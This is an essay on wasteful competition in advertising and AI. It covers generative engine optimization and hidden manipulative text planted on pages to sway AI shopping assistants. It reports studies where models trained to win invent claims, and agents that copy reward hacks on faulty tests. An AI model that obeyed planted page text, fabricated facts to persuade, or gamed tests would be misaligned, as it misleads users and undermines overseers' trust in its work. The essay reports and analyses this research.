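*Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* (2021) avoids this problem by using changes in ad position that the brands had not chosen. Rivals took 1–2% of the traffic when the brand had the top paid position and 6–15% when it lost that position. In the example above, paying £50 for the ad would save 40 to 140 visits, at a cost of 36p to £1.25 each. Defensive advertising therefore makes more sense than advertising with no rivals present, but only because rivals would otherwise take those visits.

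If both sides advertise, the brand keeps all but 1–2% of its traffic, nearly the same as if neither had advertised. Their efforts almost cancel out, but both sides still pay the search engine.

The clicks that rivals win may not be worth much either. In an earlier version of the paper, Simonov and Hill found that 46% of people who clicked on a rival's ad were back at Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 3.5–6% of those who clicked on the brand's own link. So if a rival took 90 clicks, about 41 of them would be from people who returned almost immediately. The rival would have paid for visits it could not use, and each of those visitors would have lost up to half a minute. The other visitors may have found an alternative worth considering.

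### When advertising tells buyers something

The argument for advertising is that it informs buyers who would not otherwise have known about a product. In the eBay experiments, ads on searches that didn't include eBay's name had a positive effect on new and infrequent users. But eBay spent most of the money on ads to frequent users, whose purchases didn't change, and the average return was negative.

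Economists have long distinguished these two effects. Pigou's exception for informative advertising resembles the distinction between constructive and combative advertising, which Bagwell credits to Alfred Marshall. Constructive advertising tells people what exists, where to find it and what it does, while combative advertising repeats a message to take buyers from a rival.

In the first half of the 20th century, most economists thought advertising worked mainly by persuasion. It made people loyal to a brand for no good reason, which let established firms charge more and kept new ones out. From the 1960s, economists of the Chicago School argued that advertising made markets more competitive, because buyers who know about more sellers and prices can shop around. Even an ad without facts might be informative. Phillip Nelson argued that firms offering better deals gain more from attracting customers,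 so heavy advertising is itself a sign of a good product. (As a later critic pointed out, this can fail if poor products are cheap enough to make.)

Other economists held that ads can be part of what people buy. An expensive watch may give its owner more prestige because other people have seen it advertised. On this view, an ad with no information could still benefit customers, except those who find it annoying.

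The evidence Bagwell reviews supports no single view. One of the largest older studies, by Jean-Jacques Lambin in 1976, covered 107 brands in eight Western European countries. Advertising raised a brand's own sales and reduced its rivals' sales, and the rivals often responded by advertising more. Lambin found little sign that advertising enlarged the market, and concluded that the effects of competing campaigns tended to cancel. Studies of leading Australian brands also found substantial cancellation.

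Studies of other markets, such as American cars and oranges, reported that advertising appeared to raise total sales, though a study of instant coffee in Britain did not. Results for American cigarettes were mixed. (A later section covers what happened when the government banned cigarette advertising on television.) These findings are mostly correlations, and a firm may advertise more because its sales are already rising, so they can't show how much advertising is wasteful.

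Advertising may also help smaller firms compete against larger ones. Where American states restricted the advertising of beer prices, large national brewers gained market share from smaller brewers. If all advertising cancelled out, restricting it should not have shifted market share in this way.

Estimates of how long advertising affects sales vary widely, but a 1995 survey that Bagwell cites found that, on average, the effect was largely gone within six to nine months. To keep an advantage, a firm therefore has to keep advertising, and rivals have repeated chances to respond.

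### Competing for a place in an AI's answer

People increasingly ask an AI system which product to buy instead of looking through search results. The system usually searches the web, reads several pages and writes one answer that recommends products or cites sources. Sellers now rewrite their pages so these systems mention them more often, a practice called generative engine optimization.

Sellers can enter this contest cheaply. *E-GEO* (2025) points out that a seller can use an ordinary language model to stand in for the shopping assistant, test different product descriptions on it and keep the one that ranks highest. An optimizer can repeat this as many times as the seller will pay for.

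In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether honest rewriting works. They gave language models sets of documents, such as descriptions of ten products, and asked for recommendations or answers that cited them. They then rewrote some of the documents, for instance by adding statistics, simplifying the language or putting a summary at the top, and measured whether the model mentioned the rewritten ones earlier.

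Rewriting the text mostly didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a reliable improvement. The best method moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average. Placing the product first in the material the model read moved it up by 2.77 places, so ordinary search ranking mattered far more than wording. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of the rewriting methods helped.

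Puerto and colleagues also increased the number of sellers using the two best methods from one in ten to all ten. The average gain shrank steadily and approached zero, largely because one product can move up a list only if another moves down. Early adopters had gained by moving ahead of sellers who had not yet rewritten their pages.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tests with a single seller can't predict what will happen once a method spreads. Trivedi and colleagues found the same weakness in systems trained alone and deployed among rivals. The survey recommends testing each method with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of pages using it.

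#### What happens as rivals adopt

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues at the bank Capital One have since run a test of this kind in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026). They gave a language model five pages for each question and measured each page's share of the answer, with more weight on text near the start. With no rewriting, the average page got about 20%. They then rewrote from none to all four of a page's rivals, using a mixture of methods.

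| What the page's owner does | No rivals rewrite | Average over all levels of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Adds statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Uses a method that reads rivals' pages | 32.6 | 29.9 |

An owner who does nothing loses visibility as rivals rewrite their pages. An owner who uses one simple rewriting method does better on average, but once all four rivals have rewritten, even this owner gets less than the 20% the page would have had if nobody had. As in the earlier example of two firms adopting AI, each owner has a reason to take part, although the total they are competing for has not grown.

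The method in the last row is Sourirajan and colleagues' own. They searched thousands of combinations of 15 rewriting methods, then trained a small language model to read all five pages and choose a combination that would stand out. With this method, a page's share of the answer fell by only 11.4% as the number of rivals rewriting their pages rose from zero to four, the smallest decline of any method they tested. But those rivals were using older methods. The five pages' shares must add up to 100%, so if every owner used the new method, the average share would return to 20%.

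The changes to the pages would remain. When another language model scored how faithful the answers were to the original sources, the score fell from 8.3 with no rewriting to 4.9 with the new method. Citations also became less accurate. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the faithfulness score doesn't distinguish false additions from true and useful ones, and the answers did cover more key points. They also instructed the rewriting model not to invent quotations or sources. Even so, people reading the answers could be worse off without any seller gaining an advantage.

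These results come from a simulation and may not match a commercial search engine. They are more favourable to rewriting than those of Puerto and colleagues, partly because the two studies measure different things. A page can take up more of an answer without the model mentioning it any earlier.

### Text written to manipulate the AI

Some sellers may go further and try to influence AI systems by planting text on their pages that customers aren't meant to read. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested this on two commercial services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They made web pages for fictional cameras, books and news outlets, added manipulative text to some of them, and asked the services for recommendations.

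When a single manipulator planted the text, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend its camera as a comparable rival. In a test against real cameras from well-known brands, Bing recommended the fictional cameras 34% of the time without manipulation and 59% with it. It recommended the real cameras 58% of the time, so a few lines of text made up for the lack of a reputation. A page could also influence what Bing reported about a different page, although this worked at most a quarter of the time.

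The researchers then asked the AI to recommend one of four listings and varied how many of them tried to manipulate it. Each seller did better by manipulating the AI, no matter how many others did. But as more sellers joined in, all of them received fewer recommendations than when nobody manipulated it. Claude 3 Opus, the model that Perplexity used, often refused to recommend anything when it found several manipulation attempts.

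This is a prisoner's dilemma. Honest rewriting changes how a fixed number of recommendations is divided among sellers, but manipulation on several pages reduced the total, so the sellers lost as a group. Customers got poorer advice or none.

The experiment's success rates don't describe current products. The services and models it tested are more than two years old, and Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections. Nestaas and colleagues also usually asked about pages on their own website, because their fictional products would not have appeared in an ordinary search. The incentive they found could still return whenever someone discovers a method that works.

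### Why weaker attacks can be harder to stop

Sellers who compete repeatedly might hold back from manipulating the AI for fear of retaliation. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) models two sellers who share a market worth 1 in each period. If neither manipulates, each gets one half. Manipulating costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one seller succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction *β* of its value, because the AI's answers have become less useful.

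A seller that manipulates while its rival holds back expects

½ + *p*/2 − *c*

and when both manipulate, each expects

½ − (1 − *β*)*p*²/2 − *c*

Suppose the sellers hold back until one of them manipulates, after which both manipulate for ever. The first to do so gains *p*/2 − *c* once, then loses (1 − *β*)*p*²/2 + *c* in every later period. Let *δ* be how much a seller values next period's profit compared with this period's. Restraint lasts only if

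*δ* ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²)

The surprising part is what happens when a platform makes manipulation less likely to succeed. Take *c* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.4:

| Chance of success | One-time gain | Loss in each later period | Lowest *δ* at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.605 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

If both sellers have a *δ* of 0.6, they hold back when manipulation works 80% of the time. Cutting its success rate to 40% gives them a reason to start manipulating. This halves the chance of taking the market from a rival but cuts the chance that both succeed and spoil the market to a quarter, so the threat of retaliation weakens more than the temptation. At 20%, the fixed cost matters more, and the sellers hold back again.

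A cap on success rates may also have no effect. With the same numbers, if sellers can choose how strong their manipulation is, the most profitable success rate is about 56%, so a 60% cap changes nothing. The platform would have to lower the cap to about 38% to make manipulation unprofitable. Hu calls the range in which a cap doesn't matter a "futile defense region". This result depends on the assumption that the rival retaliates at the same success rate. In practice, a seller that chose mild manipulation might face a stronger form in return, which would make starting less attractive.

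Very cheap manipulation is especially hard to deter. If manipulation costs nothing, restraint requires a *δ* of at least 0.68 when manipulation succeeds 80% of the time, and at least 0.94 when it succeeds 10% of the time. When manipulation rarely works, a seller has little to lose by trying it, because its rival's retaliation will rarely work either. AI tools that lower the cost of writing and testing manipulative text therefore make manipulation harder to deter.

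But reducing the success rate can still be worthwhile. When both sellers manipulate, the market loses an average of (1 − *β*)*p*² of its value. With *β* at 0.4, the loss is 38% at a success rate of 80% but only 0.6% at a rate of 10%. A platform that fails to stop sellers from trying to manipulate might therefore still protect its users from most of the harm.

Raising the cost of manipulation, *c*, works more reliably because it always makes restraint easier to sustain. At a success rate of 40%, manipulation is never profitable if *c* is 0.2 or more, even for a seller that cares only about today's profit. A platform could raise the cost by penalizing attempts whether or not they succeed, provided it can detect them. Sellers in Hu's model see exactly what their rival did, but a real seller sees only that its ranking has dropped and has to guess why. Hu expects this to make restraint harder.

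The platform is passive in Hu's model, but a real platform can change how it chooses sources as sellers adapt. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models this as a repeated game in which the platform sets the rules first and sees only part of what sellers do. The goal is an outcome that benefits both sides. The platform would reward good behavior with citations instead of payments, and would base those citations on content that a language model can verify.

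## How training AI to beat a rival produces deception

In the tests of AI recommendations, people planted manipulative text on purpose. A language model can also become deceptive without anyone asking for it, if its developer trains it on whichever messages win. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with simulated customers, voters and social media users. (The title refers to "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about competition that leaves the competitors worse off.)

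The experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to win people over but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

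In training, a model competed against itself by writing two messages for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The message that most of them chose won. Their personalities came from a collection of character profiles that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

### Two ways to learn from the winner

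Rejection fine-tuning keeps the winning message, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and throws away the loser. Training then adjusts the model to make the winner more probable, by lowering

loss = −average of log *P*(winner | source)

where *P* is the probability the model gives to writing that text when it sees that source. A pitch that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0.

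Text feedback, the second method, adds another task. The model also learns to predict what each of the 20 people wrote about the two messages:

loss = −average of [log *P*(winner | source) + *λ* Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | source, both messages)]

Here *tᵢ* is what person *i* wrote, and the sum runs over all 20 people. The weight *λ* on the second task was 1. A vote shows only which pitch won, but a comment can show that a customer liked one detail and disliked another.

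Neither formula measures whether a message is true. Suppose 10% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the model writes pitches in pairs, both pitches contain an invented detail in 1% of pairs, and only one does in 18%. Pitches with invented details therefore make up 1% + 0.6 × 18% = 11.8% of the winners. A model that learned to copy the winners exactly would invent details in 11.8% of its pitches after one round, and in more than half after 12.

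The audience decides which way this goes. If customers were suspicious, and an invented detail won only 40% of the time, the first round would cut the rate from 10% to 8.2%. (These percentages are made up, and El and Zou trained for a single round.)

### The advantage mostly disappears

After training, El and Zou matched the versions against one another on new items. The table shows how far each winner's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50%, in percentage points, averaged over the two models. A value of 3.2 means the audience chose the winner's messages 53.2% of the time.

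| | Rejection fine-tuning against no training | Text feedback against no training | Text feedback against rejection fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Elections | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Social media | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

On average, training gives a model a lead of 3 to 5 points over an untrained rival, but models trained with text feedback and those trained with rejection fine-tuning differ by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The choice of method can still matter in particular cases, since text feedback beat rejection fine-tuning by 3.6 points with Qwen on social media. Two rivals using the same model and method would each win half the time on average.

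One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so a deployer that lost ground to a trained rival could quickly train its own model.

### What happened to the messages

To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o check each sales pitch for misrepresentation, each campaign statement for populist language and disinformation, and each social media post for disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

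One pitch for a watch case described its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, but the article had reported at least 78. Models trained with text feedback wrote both.

El and Zou correctly report that harm rose in nine of ten cases, where each case is a combination of model and problem. Counting the two training methods separately gives 20 results, and harm rose in 18 of them. In the exception, Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback. Llama still won more often after training, so it improved its messages without making up more figures.

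Here are some of the results, with each gain next to the harm from the same model and method:

| Task and problem | Model and method | Lead over untrained model, in points | Harm before | Harm after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
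| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

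The paper's abstract combines figures from different rows. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is for Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second is for Llama with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. Qwen's gain in vote share with that method was only 2.4 points. The abstract's social media figures all come from the same model and method.

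Matching them correctly doesn't overturn the result, and Llama's own rise in election disinformation was larger than the one in the abstract. But the abstract also gives the gains in percentage points and the harms as relative increases, which makes the harms look bigger by comparison. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

Some of the relative increases also rest on very few messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation means the grader flagged about 15 pitches out of 1,024 instead of about 9. The grader made three passes, and its count for the untrained model varied from 7 to 11. The increases in populist language were smaller in relative terms but involved many more messages. For Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, the share of campaign statements using it rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, or about 34 more statements.

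After training, Qwen's sales pitches were less accurate but won no more customers, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer made-up figures. Deception therefore can't fully explain the gains. El and Zou find a strong positive correlation between gains and harm in eight of ten cases, but they calculate each correlation from only the untrained model and two trained versions.

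#### Putting the two results together

Suppose two rival news accounts use Qwen, publish 1,000 posts each and train with text feedback. Applying the measured rates gives:

| | Neither trains | Only A trains | Both train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of choices | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Posts flagged for disinformation, out of 2,000 | 33 | 65 | 96 |

A's lead disappears when B trains too, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the public now sees nearly three times as many posts with figures that weren't in the source. This is the largest rise in disinformation that El and Zou found.

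### How far to trust these results

The audience was simulated, so El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the pitch from the model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 judgments (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' 55.9%.

A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance if all 925 judgments were independent. But each participant judged up to 25 pairs, and about 19 people judged each pair, so the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Participants spent no money and couldn't check a pitch against the product. The test supports the gain in sales for one model, but it doesn't show how people would respond after discovering a false claim.

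The harm also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, sex, income, education and type of home area instead of by a character's biography. The trained models again beat the untrained ones, by 3.7 to 7.4 points on average, and the two training methods again differed by only 1.2 to 2.2 points. Misrepresentation and populist language rose in every comparison, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. Of the 20 measures of harm, 13 rose, compared with 18 for the first audience.

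The grader, GPT-4o, answered narrow questions. For disinformation, it looked only for numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the source. It would miss a false accusation that contained no number, and would flag a true statistic that the model drew from outside the source. For populism, it looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate might sincerely want to use. People checked 20 examples of each problem and agreed with the grader on 18 of the 20 for each of four problems, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

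The two models are also small by current standards, and each version was trained only once. Real rivals would study each other's new messages and train again, while customers learned whom to distrust. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might check facts and penalize fabrication. That could make fabrication less common, as with the suspicious customers above, but users who couldn't check might keep rewarding it round after round.

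#### When a bidder adapts to its opponent

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its actual abilities. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bidders' claims. After a session, an agent could review what it and its opponent had said and rewrite its own instructions.

After one revision, with no instruction to deceive, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. But it had told at least one falsehood in 94% of sessions before the revision, so the pressure to win increased deception that was already common. The low starting win rates suggest that the contest was far from even, and a single revision can't show where two bidders would end up if both kept adapting.

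Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honest strategies when revising them. These agents could still win, but their strategies worked less well in new scenarios. Across nine unseen scenarios, Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67% of the time, while its deception-guided strategy won every time.

However, the "honest" strategies still produced deception in about 40% of turns. Under them, Gemini and Kimi, two of the models, made more than five separate deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four after revising without guidance. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how well a truthful bidder would do.

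### Can training keep the gain without the deception?

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family to act as prosecutors. The cases came from records of London trials between 1674 and 1913. Each had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easier to identify than in a sales pitch. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade another AI model, acting as a juror, to convict. There was no defence lawyer, so the prosecutor had no rival.

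The prosecutor was first rewarded almost entirely for changing the juror's mind. With a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the 8-billion-parameter model raised that probability by 37 percentage points before training and 86 after. Both models also went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six. They fabricated more even in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutritional advice.

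The tactics most closely associated with success included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The model could therefore have improved its score honestly, but this reward did not favor honest tactics.

Wei and colleagues then compared several remedies:

- Explaining which tactics were acceptable, and first training the model on honest examples, reduced misconduct at the start. The effect faded once the model trained to win. Sometimes its written reasoning correctly listed the forbidden tactics and its next argument used them anyway.
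- Teaching the model to recognize fabricated claims gave it nearly perfect accuracy at spotting them, yet it used about as many bad tactics as before.
- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of bad tactic cut their number by more than half. Combined with guidance and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the penalty cut them by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one.

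The combined method kept part of the benefit, increasing the prosecutor's effect on the juror by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one, compared with roughly 76% and 132% when the reward didn't depend on how the prosecutor won. The comparison is approximate because the runs didn't all start from the same point. Distortion was harder to remove than coercion. The same AI model applied the penalty in training and counted the bad tactics afterwards, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to avoid detection by that model.

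Even so, a deployer in a contest would hesitate to give up that much persuasive power while its rival kept it.

Training for a company's interests doesn't always increase lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had a business reason to deny refunds and other entitlements. It first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, so an honest mistake would not count as a lie. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced lying, and fine-tuning in the company's favour didn't significantly increase it, although these trials were small.

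The models also differed widely before any such training. In most types of service, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under the business incentive alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases overall. Other models may therefore respond to the same pressure quite differently from the two small models in *Moloch's Bargain*.

Changing the market is another way to reduce deception. In simulated online markets, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) added warrants, a form of guarantee from the seller, to the usual reputation scores. When sellers faced higher platform fees or debt, the warrants brought deception close to zero and left both sellers and buyers better off than reputation scores alone. But during a price war, when competition was fiercest, deception was about as common with warrants as without them, because narrow profit margins had reduced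 the advantage of honest selling.

OpenAI uses a blunter safeguard. The company blocked El and Zou from fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up dishonest methods by seeing one another's work, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents wrote programs to solve problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. They could submit honest code or report the fault, but the rules forbade code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

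When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When 68 agents working alone received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

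Other experiments kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Almost every agent copied the cheat when it was recorded as accepted by the system. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, and they learn from the code how to pass a test that honest work can't.

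Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled submissions of six others. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

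#### From teammates to rivals

Vaid's experiments show that agents can take up a forbidden method without competing. Because one agent's success took nothing from another, the experiments can't show whether a rival would copy a cheat to avoid losing, or how much of the advantage would remain after it did. Rival sellers don't usually share their code, but they can read each other's advertisements and see which ones a platform promotes.

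Competition may add to the effect. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared their successful submissions. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, and the method spread. Some agents were reluctant at first but later adopted it "in response to competitive pressure". Others objected and reported the cheating.

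A rival that loses customers because of a cheat also has a reason to expose it, which a teammate may not have. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that the system had accepted it. If rival sellers' agents respond in the same way, complaints will do the most good before a platform starts rewarding the cheat.

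## Political campaigns and AI persuasion

Election campaigns compete for shares of the same vote, so any share one candidate gains, the others lose. Researchers have measured the effects of campaign advertisements, phone calls and doorstep visits for decades, so there is good evidence about what happens when both sides campaign hard. Experiments with AI persuaders are much newer and usually test one persuader at a time.

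### When both sides advertise on television

American campaigns buy most of their television advertising by media market, a group of counties that get the same local stations. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) uses the borders between these markets to study the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Neighbouring counties in the same state can belong to different markets, so their residents can see very different numbers of ads. Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois, for example, are both rural, with about 22,000 people each. Fayette gets its stations from St. Louis, a market that also serves voters in Missouri, where the 2008 race was close. In the last 60 days before that election, St. Louis stations aired thousands of presidential ads, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than 20.

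Comparing such neighbouring counties shows the ads' effect if nothing else relevant changes at the border. Spenkuch and Toniatti can't prove that nothing else does, but the characteristics they could observe explained less than 1% of the difference in advertising between the counties.

The study found that the total number of ads had almost no effect on turnout. Across all counties, ten more ads per adult go with turnout about 0.2 percentage points higher, but campaigns advertise most where people are likely to vote anyway. The relationship nearly vanishes when neighbouring counties are compared.

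An imbalance in ads between the parties did affect the vote margin, which moved by about half a percentage point when the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other.

Suppose each campaign shows the average voter 44 ads. There is no imbalance, so the ads leave the margin where it was. If A then stops advertising, B has an advantage of 44 ads, and the margin moves by about 1 point in B's favour. If A had been half a point ahead, it would now lose. Someone who looked only at the balanced contest would conclude that the ads did nothing, yet neither side could safely drop them. (This assumes that the last ad works as well as the first, for which Spenkuch and Toniatti find some support.)

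Real campaigns are seldom so evenly matched. Before the 2008 election, the average adult saw about 45 ads for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that the ads changed about 2.2 million voting decisions, some in each direction. Cutting Obama's ads to McCain's level would have reduced his lead by more than half a million votes. The two campaigns spent about $366 million on television, or roughly $170 for each decision they changed.

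The flat turnout figure also combines two opposite effects that roughly offset each other. Spenkuch and Toniatti used voters' addresses to compare party supporters living near a market border. On the side with about 20 more Democratic ads per adult, turnout among registered Democrats was almost two points higher relative to registered Republicans. Democrats were more likely to vote, and Republicans seem to have been less likely, although the Republican result was less consistent. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, who studied elections between 2000 and 2018, conclude instead that ads work mainly by changing people's minds. They also find much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones.

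### Cancelling out, or having no effect

Campaigning looks less effective in field experiments, in which a campaign contacts some voters at random and leaves similar voters alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election raised support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. Allowing for chance, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points. Their own experiments, mostly of doorstep canvassing in 2016, also found an average effect of about zero near election day.

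Kalla and Broockman found that the effect of campaign visits was close to zero, and their method rules out the explanation that each side's visits undid the other's. Suppose A's canvassers visit 1,000 voters and skip another 1,000, chosen at random. B's campaign doesn't know who is in which group, so it treats both the same, and any difference between them comes from A's visits alone. They write that the effects are minimal "not because campaign effects cancel each other out" but because on average there are none.

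A campaign deciding what to spend needs to know whether its visits have no effect or are offset by its opponent's. If they have no effect, either side can stop without losing votes. If they offset each other, the campaigns are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they can save money without giving one side an advantage only by stopping together.

Kalla and Broockman suggest that by the last weeks of a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have heard the arguments they care about, so another message adds little. Campaign contact worked better when voters had no party label to guide them. It shifted votes on ballot measures by about 3 points, and a canvassing organization that took part in their new studies raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia primary. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, the same organization's late-summer visits raised support by roughly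 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

Competition may explain part of the null result, because a voter who has already heard both sides is hard to persuade by repeating one side's message, even if the earlier messages had an effect. Kalla and Broockman allow that a whole campaign may have cumulative effects that a single visit doesn't reveal.

Their results are also compatible with the television study. In that study, 22 extra ads changed the margin by half a point, which is a quarter of a point in one candidate's share of the vote. That lies inside their confidence interval, and an experiment on a single letter or visit could easily miss an effect of that size.

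### How far chatbots move people

A chatbot can answer a voter's objections, which an advertisement can't. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbot persuasion during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations moved people towards the candidate they had liked less. However, Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

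A second large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that persuasion rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. A campaign with a much larger model than its rival would therefore have an advantage, but not an enormous one.

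Chatbots have not always been more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent difference between a chatbot and a 30-to-60-second campaign video, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and nearly 13,000 people. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of people who took the position it argued for.

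| | Campaign video | Average of four chatbots | Best chatbot | Worst chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower college fees for illegal immigrants | 13.5 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 5.9 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the figure for that video from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The comparison also favours the chatbots in one respect, because they typically wrote about 600 words over seven exchanges, while the video lasted a minute at most.

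For rival campaigns, the gap between the best and worst chatbots may matter more than their average effect. On both issues, that gap was only about half as large as the gap between chatbots and videos, so two campaigns with different chatbots would be more evenly matched than a campaign with a chatbot and one with only videos. Instructions also changed how persuasive a chatbot was. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, although the same instruction had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

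#### Chatbots against experts

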